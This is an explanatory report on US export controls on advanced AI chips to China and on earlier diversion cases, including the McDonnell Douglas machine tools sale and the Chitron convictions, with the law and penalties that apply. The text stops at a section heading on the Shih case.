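# Smuggling of Advanced AI Chips into China: US Export Controls, Earlier Technology Diversion and the Record of Penalties

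## What the chip rules forbid and how violations are punished

Advanced AI chips are processors that do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips discussed here, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China, and for most of that time its policy has been to refuse one. Chips have still reached China through resellers, who bought them and shipped them on under false papers, and through front companies, which placed orders to hide the real buyer. Some Chinese firms have instead used the chips over the internet, in data centres abroad.

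Diversion means sending an item to a user, place or use other than the one declared or licensed, and it is much older than AI. This first part explains the rules on chips, what counts as breaking them, and how the government may legally punish violators.

### Who makes the rules, and why chips are in them

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries, users or uses without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is responsible for controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It writes and enforces the rules and decides on licence applications under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

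US export controls also apply outside the United States. Shipping a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another (a re-export) can require a licence, as can transferring it between two firms within a foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment. A chip sent from a factory in Taiwan to a server maker in Singapore can therefore be subject to US law even if it never enters the United States.

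The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons for the chip controls in the rule that began them, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, run autonomous weapons, improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. BIS also pointed to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. This policy makes it hard to tell a harmless customer from a military one, which is a reason to control chip exports to the whole country rather than only to suspect buyers.

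Whether the controls achieve their military purpose is less clear. In an explainer on the 2023 version of the rules, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it an open question how far they would slow China's use of AI in weapons.

### The first test, and the chip that passed it

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be 4,800 or more. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Longer numbers are more precise and take more work to multiply. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that refusal was the default.

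Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training AI models at the time, narrowly met both thresholds. Its data sheet lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which has the same arithmetic units and the same score but links that run at 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 needed no licence because the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds.

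The slower links do hinder training somewhat, because a large model is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But BIS came to believe that such chips could still offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET.

### Total processing performance and density

BIS therefore rewrote the test a year later. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a second rule with the same opening title, link speed disappeared and two other quantities took its place:

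- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
- Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area, in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the score can be calculated by multiplying the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest score counts. BIS uses the speed for ordinary, dense data, not the doubled speed that manufacturers often advertise, which applies only when many of the numbers are zero ("sparse" data).

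The die area counts only logic silicon made with a non-planar transistor design, which in practice covers most chips of the last decade. Memory stacks in the same package do not count. Density is a rough measure of how advanced a chip is. In CSET's plausible account of why BIS added it, officials worried that Chinese firms would buy weaker chips in larger numbers, and wanted to lower the performance threshold from 4,800 to 1,600. That change alone would have restricted gaming cards and discontinued data-centre chips. Adding density let officials restrict newer, more efficient chips without restricting the old ones.

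The rules set two tiers of control for chips designed or marketed for data centres. A chip needs a full licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. In the lighter tier, an exporter to China must give BIS 25 days' notice and wait for an answer. This tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but under 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92. Gaming chips face only the lighter tier, and only if their TPP is 4,800 or more.

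These are the four chips that come up most often. The speeds, link speeds and die areas for the first three are from Nvidia's published specifications, and the H100 figures are for the version made for large servers. The H20 figures are those that circulated in the trade when Nvidia introduced the chip for China.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions, dense) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
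|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | 900 | No | No |

The A800 was restricted immediately, because its TPP had always been over 4,800 and its slower links no longer exempted it. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 at which the lighter tier begins. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into that tier if its density is at least 3.2, but the H20's density is 2.91. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with much of the arithmetic circuitry switched off. This lowers its TPP, and also its density, because the idle silicon still counts as area. The 32-point margin is hard to explain unless the chip was designed to stay under the threshold, and doing so is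 lawful.

BIS said the 2023 change was meant to catch chips that fell below the old threshold but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, so it was considerably weaker for training. But TPP does not measure memory speed, which is often what matters most for running a finished model. The H20 can move about 4 terabytes per second to and from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

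The 2023 rule also extended the chip controls, which had covered China and Macau, to 43 more countries by CSET's count. Most were in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and BIS added them largely out of concern about diversion. BIS also began to consider where a buyer has its headquarters. A German subsidiary of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, now needed a licence to buy an H100, while a German-owned company in Germany did not. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not on the list of countries until November 2026, so for three years a shipment to an apparently local buyer in any of them needed no licence. This made them convenient for transshipment, the practice of moving goods through a third country on the way to their real destination.

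### Reversals in 2025 and the opening to H200 sales

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted the world's countries into tiers for chip licences and controlled the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Companies and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, although BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The withdrawal was not a general loosening of controls, and on the day of the May announcement BIS also issued guidance on the warning signs of diversion, according to an earlier article from the firm, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

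Between those two dates, on 9 April 2025, US officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. They notified the company directly, without publishing a new threshold. Nvidia told investors to expect a charge of about $5.5 billion. In July the company said the government had promised it licences, and in August President Trump confirmed an arrangement under which Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. The H20 had gone from legal to blocked to licensable in about four months, with no change to its specifications.

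A bigger step followed on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20. Hours before Trump's announcement, the Justice Department had announced charges against a network accused of smuggling the same kind of chip. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Elizabeth Warren and six other senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether he agreed with the Justice Department that such smuggling threatened national security. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the policy in a BIS press release, arguing that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

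The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users from China and seven other places. The government takes its share through a 25 per cent tariff, which applies when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

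Exporters still need a licence, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports to China from third countries and for sales to Chinese-owned firms abroad. Sending H200s from Malaysia to Shenzhen without a licence is still illegal in 2026.

The legal trade did not immediately replace the illegal one either. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). House committee records that came out in November cover licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the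 H200, in its third quarter. After that it stopped shipping them, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### Three things people call evasion

Newspapers and politicians use "evasion" for conduct that the law treats very differently.

The main violation is illegal export or re-export. A seller ships restricted chips to China without a licence, ships them to Malaysia knowing that they will go on to China, or lies on the export papers about what is being shipped or who will use it. Most of the chip cases later in this report involve allegations of this kind.

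Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's weaker A800 chips before the 2023 rule took effect, and H20s before April 2025, because neither needed an export licence at the time. BIS in effect conceded that its thresholds were badly drawn when it redrew them, but selling a chip beneath them broke no law. Counts of Nvidia chips in China that combine legally sold chips with smuggled ones therefore overstate the smuggling.

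Renting is the hardest of the three to classify. A Chinese company can pay a data centre abroad for time on its chips, send in data and take out a trained model without any chip entering China. CSET pointed out in 2023 that under the new controls, Chinese companies could no longer easily buy restricted chips for their own foreign data centres, but could still rent them from cloud providers headquartered outside China, including American ones.

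The Wall Street Journal documented one such arrangement in November 2025. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought servers with about 2,300 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H100 and which Nvidia may not sell to China. INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, was the customer for the computing power. The chips stayed in Indonesia, which was not then on the list of countries to which exports needed a licence.

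Before November 2026, renting chips to Chinese companies was generally treated as legal, and no threshold in the chip rules clearly prohibited it, but calling it lawful needs some care. BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a data centre could require a licence if the supplier knew they would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give BIS express authority over remote access, which suggests many members doubted that existing law covered ordinary rental. The BIS rule of November 2026 now requires a licence for large-scale rental to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deals contestable.

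### The penalties

The main criminal provision is the *Penalties* section of the Export Control Reform Act in the U.S. Code. A person who wilfully violates the controls, or attempts or conspires to do so, faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A convicted offender also forfeits the goods, the gross proceeds and any property used in the crime.

In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove that the person acted "wilfully", meaning that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Courts generally do not require knowledge of the particular regulation, following the Supreme Court's reading of the word in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a firearms case, so a broker who has never heard of TPP can still be guilty. But the government has to show more than a careless sale, so prosecutors look for evidence such as false labels, invented customers and messages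 about avoiding customs.

Prosecutors often add a charge under the smuggling statute, section 554 of the federal criminal code. Anyone who fraudulently or knowingly exports goods in violation of any US law or regulation faces up to 10 years in prison under it. Judges set sentences case by case, usually far below the statutory maximums.

In civil cases, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine a company for each violation. The maximum is $300,000 or double what the transaction was worth, whichever is higher. BIS adjusts the fixed sum for inflation, generally every year, and in 2025 it was $374,474. Most civil violations carry strict liability, so a company is liable even if it did not know of the violation. Its state of mind still affects the size of the fine, because the Act allows BIS to weigh culpability, seriousness and cooperation.

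For a large company, the civil fine can be a bigger threat than the criminal fine. An illegal sale of servers worth $10 million carries a maximum criminal fine under the Act of $1 million per violation and a maximum civil fine of $20 million. A company has the right to a formal hearing before BIS imposes a penalty, but most cases end earlier in an administrative settlement, in which the company agrees to pay, usually without a trial.

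Two further measures restrict trade and can do more harm than a fine. A denial order bars a person from taking any part in transactions subject to the US export rules, which for an electronics trader may mean closing the business. After a conviction under the Act or the smuggling statute, BIS can bar someone from exporting for up to 10 years. It can also issue a temporary denial order before any finding of guilt, to stop a violation that looks imminent. The Entity List names organisations to which no one may send controlled items without a licence. BIS and other departments can add a company without a conviction if they judge it a risk to national security or foreign policy. Listing is the usual tool against firms in China, whose managers will probably never appear in an American court, but it does not stop a smuggler who then registers a new company.

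The Act's penalty section contains no limitation period, so the general federal limit of five years applies to both criminal charges and civil penalties. In 2024 Congress doubled the period to ten years for sanctions violations but not for export-control violations. For a single illegal shipment in November 2022, the month after the first chip rule, prosecutors have until November 2027. A judge can suspend the period for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from abroad, and in a conspiracy the period starts only with the last act.

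### Who investigates and who prosecutes

BIS has its own special agents. Under the Act they may issue subpoenas, search and seize goods, carry firearms, make arrests and run undercover operations, including through companies set up for the purpose. BIS officials also conduct end-use checks, visiting the declared address to see whether the item is there and whether the owner is using it as declared.

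At the Department of Homeland Security, customs officers can inspect and detain cargo at the border, and Homeland Security Investigations agents pursue smuggling cases, often jointly with BIS and the FBI.

Only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases, which it does through the local US attorney's office, usually with its National Security Division. BIS handles civil penalties itself. A single investigation is often both criminal and civil, and may begin with a detained parcel, a failed end-use check or a tip from an employee. Whether it leads to criminal charges depends heavily on the evidence of intent. If agents find that the chips are gone but cannot prove that the seller knew where they were going, a civil penalty may be the only option.

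## Machine tools sold to China in 1994

In September 1994 the Commerce Department licensed McDonnell Douglas, an American aircraft maker, to export used machine tools to China for building civilian airliners. Six of the machines went instead to a factory in Nanchang that made cruise missiles and attack aircraft as well as civilian goods. The case ended in November 2001 with still no agreement on what the seller and the buyer had known when they applied for the licences.

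### The tools and the buyer

McDonnell Douglas was closing a government-owned plant in Columbus, Ohio, where the tools had made parts for the B-1 bomber, the C-17 military transport and the Peacekeeper missile. The buyer was the China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC), a state company that was the main purchasing arm of China's military and also bought for many civilian aviation firms. CATIC and McDonnell Douglas already had a 1992 contract, worth about $1 billion, under which they were to build 40 airliners in China for the country's domestic "trunk" routes, a project called Trunkliner.

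In February 1994 CATIC agreed to pay $5.4 million for a mixed lot from Columbus. Much of it was desks, chairs and shelving, which needed no licence. The lot also included 19 machine tools that did need one, according to *Export Controls* (1996), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office. Boeing (1999), which had bought McDonnell Douglas two years earlier, valued these tools at about $1.4 million in a statement on the case.

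Ten of the 19 were five-axis machines. These move the cutter or workpiece in three directions and rotate it about two axes, so they can cut complicated parts that are light and strong, such as wing structures and landing gear. They can also make moulds for consumer products. China could not yet mass-produce such machines to Western standards, though industry officials told GAO that Japanese and German firms were marketing theirs there. The sale also included a hydraulic stretch press, which forms sheet metal into large pieces of fuselage. Much of the later case was about this press.

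### A licence for a factory that did not exist

McDonnell Douglas applied for the licences in May 1994. It told officials that the tools would go to a "CATIC Machining Center" in Beijing to make Trunkliner parts. It said that construction of the center would begin that October and that CATIC would store the machines until the building was ready.

Many people in the Defense Department doubted this. The military's Joint Staff recommended refusal because it saw a high probability that the Chinese armed forces would get the technology, according to *Chapter 10* of the report by the Cox Committee (1999), a House select committee that investigated China's acquisition of American technology. The Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the tools provided more capacity than 40 airliners required. Informants also supplied a list of the Columbus equipment on which an aircraft factory in Shenyang had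 circled the items it wanted. The list had reportedly been found in the rubbish at a CATIC subsidiary in California. Some officials took it as proof of a planned diversion, but it was weaker evidence than that, because GAO names Shenyang's aircraft company as one of the four Trunkliner factories to which CATIC had at first planned to sell the tools.

In May 1994, the month of the applications, McDonnell Douglas and CATIC agreed in principle to amend the airliner contract, and in July the press reported that only 20 of the 40 aircraft would be built in China. In August the company nevertheless assured the Defense Department that it had "a firm binding contract" for 40. It signed the amendment reducing the number in November. The company later said that the government had known a cut was possible. Notes of a June briefing, which the Cox Committee obtained, give this some support, as they show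 company representatives mentioning talks about the mix of aircraft.

Commerce officials argued that the risk was low because McDonnell Douglas staff would work at the centre for at least four years, the tools were 9 to 26 years old, and CATIC could buy similar ones elsewhere. Commerce did not do a pre-licence check on the centre, since there was no building to visit.

The agencies agreed to approve the sale with 14 conditions. CATIC had to keep the machines in one place until the centre was ready and use them only for Trunkliner and related civilian work. Once the machines were installed, meters would log their running hours, McDonnell Douglas would report every quarter for two years, and an American official would visit. A senior CATIC official also had to promise in writing that the company would use the tools as stated.

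Embassy staff in Beijing obtained that promise on 13 September 1994. In the cable reporting it, they added that CATIC had not decided where to build the centre and might choose another city. Commerce issued the licences the next day. Its officials told GAO that they had raised the matter with McDonnell Douglas before issuing them, but they had no record of the conversation and the company knew of none. Defense officials said they never received the cable.

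### What the inspectors found

CATIC was responsible for packing and shipping. The equipment left for China between November 1994 and February 1995, except for four machines that stayed with a supplier in New York. On 24 March 1995 McDonnell Douglas checked on the other 15. Nine were at two sites in the port of Tianjin. CATIC said the remaining six were at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which had no part in Trunkliner and was more than 800 miles south of Beijing.

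The company reported this to Commerce on 4 April. Its employee had seen the crates in Tianjin, but for Nanchang he had only a letter in which CATIC said that the machines were still packed.

Nobody from the company inspected the machines until 23 August, when Robert Hitt, who ran its China programme, visited Nanchang with a colleague. Factory officials told them that one machine was indoors "to protect it from the elements". Hitt insisted on seeing it and found the stretch press partly assembled in a building whose doorways were all too small for it, so the builders must have put up the walls around it. The building already had trenches for the power cables. American embassy officials could not inspect the machines themselves because the Chinese government objected to such checks.

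Three weeks before Hitt's visit, McDonnell Douglas had asked Commerce to let all six machines stay in Nanchang to make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles. Commerce refused, and CATIC eventually moved them to a Trunkliner plant in Shanghai. The last pieces of the press arrived on 5 August 1996, 16 months after the company's first report. Managers in Shanghai told GAO that they already had two presses and no plans to use a third. This seems inconsistent with the company's claim that Trunkliner needed every tool.

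Prosecutors later confirmed that China's military aerospace industry had used none of the equipment. Commerce took this as a sign that concerns about the tools' military value were overstated. GAO disagreed, pointing out that the Chinese had only partly installed one press when the discovery of the diversion stopped them.

### Conditions that depend on the buyer

The conditions were of some use. About five weeks after the last shipment, the inspection that the licences required found the machines in the wrong places. A senior Commerce official told GAO that CATIC's written promise had given the United States the leverage to insist on moving them.

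But most of the monitoring was to start only after the machines were installed at the Machining Center, which CATIC never built. The meters and quarterly reports would have had limited value anyway. A meter records how long a machine has run but not what it has made. One official warned during the licensing review that McDonnell Douglas staff might recognise that a part was not for Trunkliner but could not tell whether it was military. McDonnell Douglas would also have been inspecting machines it had sold, while it had a $1 billion contract to protect.

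Checks after delivery are also weak because the buyer already has the goods. Six weeks after the report, Commerce suspended the licences for the four machines still in New York. It could also threaten future sales, but it could not retrieve the six machines in Nanchang without the cooperation of the company that had sent them there. CATIC's word should have been tested before the licences were granted, by asking for evidence of the centre. McDonnell Douglas acknowledged to the Cox Committee that it had never asked for architectural drawings or floor plans.

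The 2026 policy on H200 chips also relies partly on the buyer, since a Chinese purchaser must screen its own customers. A chip would be harder to trace than these machine tools were, because it can be installed without foundations or a purpose-built building.

### From report to indictment

Commerce's enforcement office did not open an investigation until November 1995, after the Defense Department formally asked for one. Officials explained that they had expected to correct the problem through the licences. Later that month the office's Los Angeles agents requested a temporary denial order against CATIC. Headquarters refused, saying that their report lacked shipping documents and was in the wrong format, although it added that the violations "do appear to be deliberate and substantial". Officials also told GAO that such an order was not meant for past violations. The agents suspected that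 the technical objections were a pretext. The case went to the Justice Department.

On 19 October 1999 a federal grand jury in Washington returned a 16-count indictment against CATIC, three of its affiliates and two of its employees, Hu Boru and Yan Liren, along with McDonnell Douglas, its subsidiary Douglas Aircraft, and Hitt. The charges covered 13 of the machines and 10 licences. According to the Department of Commerce announcement, prosecutors alleged that the licence applications were false about the Beijing factory and the airliner contract. They also alleged that CATIC had sold some of the tools that required licences to Nanchang before McDonnell Douglas applied, and that the company had concealed a visit by Nanchang officials to inspect equipment in Columbus.

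CATIC was the first Chinese government entity the United States had charged with violating export controls, according to the Associated Press story in CBS News' *China Export Indictments*. From the day of the indictment, before any verdict, the State Department refused arms-export licences to all the defendants and their affiliates, with case-by-case exceptions, as it announced in the Federal Register (2000). For a defence contractor, this could cost more than the maximum fines of about $10 million.

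### What the company and CATIC said

Boeing denied that McDonnell Douglas had committed any crime. It said the company had discovered the diversion, reported it promptly and had the tools moved before anyone could misuse them. It also said the company had passed on everything CATIC told it and had no reason to disbelieve any of it. According to Boeing, Trunkliner was a live project, and CATIC had confirmed its plan for the machining centre to the American embassy the day before the licences were issued. CATIC did confirm the plan, but said in the same conversation that it had not chosen a site. Prosecutors also disputed how voluntary the report of the diversion was, saying the company made it in response to a Commerce inquiry.

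CATIC told McDonnell Douglas in July 1995 that it had intended to set up the centre with Monitor Aerospace, a New York parts maker, but that the talks had failed. Monitor's president, Doug Monitto, supported part of this account. He told the Cox Committee that he had signed a memorandum with CATIC in January 1994 and that its officials had shown him a site in a Beijing industrial park. The plan for the centre was therefore not simply invented for the licence forms.

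Nanchang's managers apologised for unpacking the press. They wrote that they had expected permission for second-hand equipment to be a formality and had started on the foundations to save time. But the two McDonnell Douglas visitors thought the building had been planned for years, possibly since the purchase agreement of December 1993. Nanchang had also sent people to Columbus to help oversee the packing. China's Foreign Ministry denied any wrongdoing.

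### The case against Hitt

Hitt, who had uncovered the installation of the press, was the only McDonnell Douglas employee charged. He faced one count of conspiracy. Judge Friedman (2000) dismissed it in *United States v. Hitt* in July 2000 because the five-year limitation period had run out. Friedman read the indictment as describing a plan to obtain export licences. That plan had succeeded on 14 September 1994, and prosecutors brought the charge five years and five weeks later.

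An appeals court upheld the dismissal by two votes to one on 8 May 2001. Judge Rogers (2001), in *United States of America v. Robert Hitt*, reasoned that the grand jury had alleged that only the CATIC side aimed to divert the tools, so the shipments within the five years could not extend a plan that Hitt had shared. Judge Williams, dissenting, thought this reading too narrow, because licences would do little to please McDonnell Douglas's customer if nobody used them.

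McDonnell Douglas had signed six waivers of the time limit while the government considered whether to charge it. Hitt's lawyers said prosecutors never asked him for one. Prosecutors had also wrongly attributed to him a memorandum about the $3.2 million the company might lose without a licence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Export Case Ruling May Favor Boeing*, the appeal ruling also threatened the case against the company, because that case depended partly on what Hitt had known.

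### The settlements of 2001

Three days after that ruling, CATIC's Californian affiliate TAL Industries pleaded no contest to one felony, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. TAL had certified in April 1994 that the stretch press would stay in a Beijing warehouse until the factory was ready. It did not contest that prosecutors could prove it had intended to send the press to Nanchang. TAL was the first company wholly owned by the Chinese state to waive sovereign immunity and be convicted of a crime in the United States, according to the Department of Commerce's *People's Republic of China Corporate Entity Waives Sovereign Immunity and Enters Plea* (2001).

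| Defendant | Criminal case | Civil settlement |
|---|---|---|
| TAL Industries | No-contest plea, $1 million fine and five years' probation, May 2001 | $1.32 million and a 10-year export ban |
| CATIC and two other affiliates | Resolved by TAL's plea | Five-year export ban, wholly suspended |
| McDonnell Douglas | All charges dropped, November 2001 | $2.12 million |
| Robert Hitt | Dismissed as out of time, July 2000 | None announced |

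Neither of the 2001 settlement announcements mentions Hu or Yan, and no one went to prison under the settlements.

Commerce had alleged that McDonnell Douglas's own applications contained false and misleading statements, and the settlement left that allegation untested. Boeing (2001) therefore claimed too much when it said that the outcome confirmed "no wrongdoing" and that McDonnell Douglas had paid only because it was strictly liable for what CATIC did.

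The penalties paid totaled $4.44 million. This was less than CATIC had paid for all the machine tools, but about three times Boeing's figure for the tools that required export licenses. TAL's penalties came more than six years after the last shipment, and McDonnell Douglas's came nearly seven years after it.

These were heavy civil fines by the standards of the time. McDonnell Douglas's $2.12 million was the maximum for the alleged violations and the second-largest civil fine Commerce had ever imposed in an export case, according to the department's *Commerce Department Imposes $2.12 Million Civil Penalty on McDonnell Douglas* (2001). The next-largest civil penalty after TAL's in the tables published alongside the department's *FY 2001 Criminal Cases* was $237,000. But the McDonnell Douglas fine was unlikely to trouble Boeing, which had bought the company for $16.3 billion. CATIC, which had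 given the written promise, paid no fine in its own name and could keep buying American goods as long as it complied with the terms of its suspended ban.

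## Brokers convicted of sending military chips to China

Nobody went to prison over the machine tools in Nanchang, but in two later cases federal juries convicted suppliers of Chinese military buyers, and judges sent them to prison. Zhen Zhou Wu and his former wife, Yufeng Wei, ran Chitron Electronics, which shipped electronic parts from Massachusetts for about a decade. Yi-Chi Shih, an engineer in Los Angeles, got an American manufacturer to make custom microwave chips by pretending they would stay in the United States.

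To convict a defendant of illegal export, the government had to prove that the item needed a licence for China on the day it left, and that the defendant knew it was unlawful to send it without one. In both cases, the main difficulty in court was whether the items had needed a licence. Knowledge is normally harder to prove, because jurors have to infer it, but both sets of defendants had left e-mails that made theirs fairly plain.

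### Chitron's parts and customers

Wu founded Chitron in Shenzhen in 1996 to buy parts abroad and sell them in China. The company specialised in military and industrial components. He opened a purchasing office in Massachusetts the same year and put Wei in charge. By 2007 Chitron had more than 200 employees and was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on parts from dozens of American suppliers, according to the appeal ruling by Chief Judge Lynch (2013), *US v. Wu*.

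The individual export charges covered a small part of this trade. Two involved phase shifters, microchips that adjust the timing of a wave and have uses in military radar. The jury's other export convictions involved converters, which turn analogue signals into digital ones or the reverse. Ordinary phones and video players also contain converters, but Chitron's worked at temperatures from −55 to 125 °C, a range more typical of military systems.

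Wu sought out Chinese military factories and research institutes as customers, and by 2007 they made up 25 per cent of Chitron's sales, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Convicted of Illegally Exporting Electronics Components*. These customers included institutes of the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which develops and makes electronics for the armed forces. Some of Chitron's buyers were on the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges* (2012).

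### The route through Hong Kong

American suppliers delivered the parts to Chitron's office in Waltham, Massachusetts. Staff there sent them to freight forwarders in Hong Kong, who repackaged them and sent them on to Shenzhen. In 2005 Chitron replaced the forwarders with its own Hong Kong office, a single room with one part-time employee. Wei listed Hong Kong as the final destination on the export declarations and entered the code for "no license required".

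At the time, an exporter could generally send such converters to Hong Kong without a licence, but not to mainland China. But goods passing through one place on their way to another counted as exports to the second. Wu and Wei said they used Hong Kong because it was cheaper. On appeal, they added that an exception for re-exports from Hong Kong covered them. Lynch rejected this argument because the exception could at most help a Hong Kong merchant who re-exported American goods. If it also protected the American exporter, anyone could escape the controls by shipping through Hong Kong.

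### What Wu and Wei knew

By 1996, someone at the Massachusetts office had printed pages of the export regulations and filed them in a box marked "Wu files". In April 1997 Wei told Wu that the courier UPS had said a part needed a licence. That month a supplier refused to sell to her after she mentioned a customer in China. She wrote to Wu that the "big lesson" was to avoid giving suppliers "extra" information, and he agreed.

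The instructions to staff became more explicit. After an employee, Maylyn Murphy, reported that suppliers were asking where the parts went, Wu replied that "the key is to avoid submitting end user information". In August 2002 Wei suggested putting a different part number on the shipping papers. In another e-mail she wrote that she had to reduce a shipment's value to under $2,500, below which many exports need no declaration.

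By 2005 suppliers were telling Murphy "every day" that parts for China needed licences. One supplier's price quotations listed the phase shifters' category on the arms-export list. Stephen Gigliotti, who took over from Wei as office manager in 2007, attended a day of training on export law and came back alarmed. He proposed a system of checks, which Wu called an overreaction. When Gigliotti tried again in October, Wu told him, "I'm not afraid to go to jail. Are you?" Gigliotti resigned the next day, and Wu introduced some checks only afterwards.

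Wei testified that she had taken "ultimate consignee" on the declarations to mean whoever received the package. But a former employee testified that she had called the Commerce Department, learned that the term meant the final user, and told Wei. The jury never saw a January 2003 e-mail in which Wei told a lawyer that Chitron did not want to do illegal business but was "not 100% sure about the law". Her defence lawyer gave it to prosecutors only on the morning of her testimony, and withdrew it when they objected.

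Agents arrested Wu and Wei in 2008 after a joint investigation by the Commerce Department, immigration and customs agents, the FBI and Defense Department investigators. Neither Lynch's ruling nor the government's announcements explain what prompted the investigation. Many people could have reported Chitron, since suppliers had been turning it away for years and several employees had objected to what it was doing.

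### The First Circuit on who decides what is controlled

The jury convicted both in May 2010, after a 23-day trial. Wu received 97 months in prison and Wei 36. In March 2013 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld most of the convictions but threw out the two phase-shifter counts against each of them.

Those counts depended on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of arms and military parts. At the time, the list described many components by purpose, without naming models or giving technical limits. The relevant category covered parts "specifically designed or modified" for certain military electronics, unless they were in normal commercial use. Officials had disagreed about the phase shifters. The Commerce Department classified them as dual-use items in 2002, but a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer verbally in 2003 that they belonged under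 the State Department's arms controls. The State Department ruled on one of the two models in December 2007, 18 months after Chitron had exported it. It made no such ruling on the other, but certified to the court before trial that the list covered it.

The trial judge, Patti Saris, told the jurors not to question the State Department's conclusions. Lynch held that this instruction kept them from deciding an element of the crime. The jury had to decide for itself whether the parts met the list's description when they left the country in June 2006, and an official could not settle the matter afterwards. She compared the case to that of a man who thinks the barrel of his unregistered shotgun is shorter than the legal limit of 18 inches. If the barrel is actually longer, he has not committed the crime of possessing an unregistered firearm.

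The court upheld the conspiracy convictions because people can conspire to export a controlled item even if the item turns out not to be controlled. Lynch also rejected the argument that the arms list was too vague to enforce. She wrote that experienced traders could have asked the State Department for a ruling before shipping, and that the law punished only wilful violations.

Saris had given a similar instruction about the converters, but Lynch found that error harmless. The Commerce Department's list gave the temperature range, and the manufacturer's ordering information gave the same range for the 60 converters that Chitron shipped on 8 May 2004. A Commerce expert had explained the comparison to the jury, and the defence did not dispute the specifications. Prosecutors in AI chip cases should find it similarly easy to prove that a chip meets the listed specification, since jurors can also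 check its total processing performance against a data sheet.

With two counts gone, each sentence fell by 13 months. Wu was resentenced to 84 months and fined $15,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Chinese National Sentenced For Illegally Exporting Military Electronics Components*. Wei received 23 months, the same office announced in *Woman Sentenced For Illegally Exporting Electronics Components Used In Military Radar*. Both faced deportation after their sentences.

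### Shih's order from an American foundry

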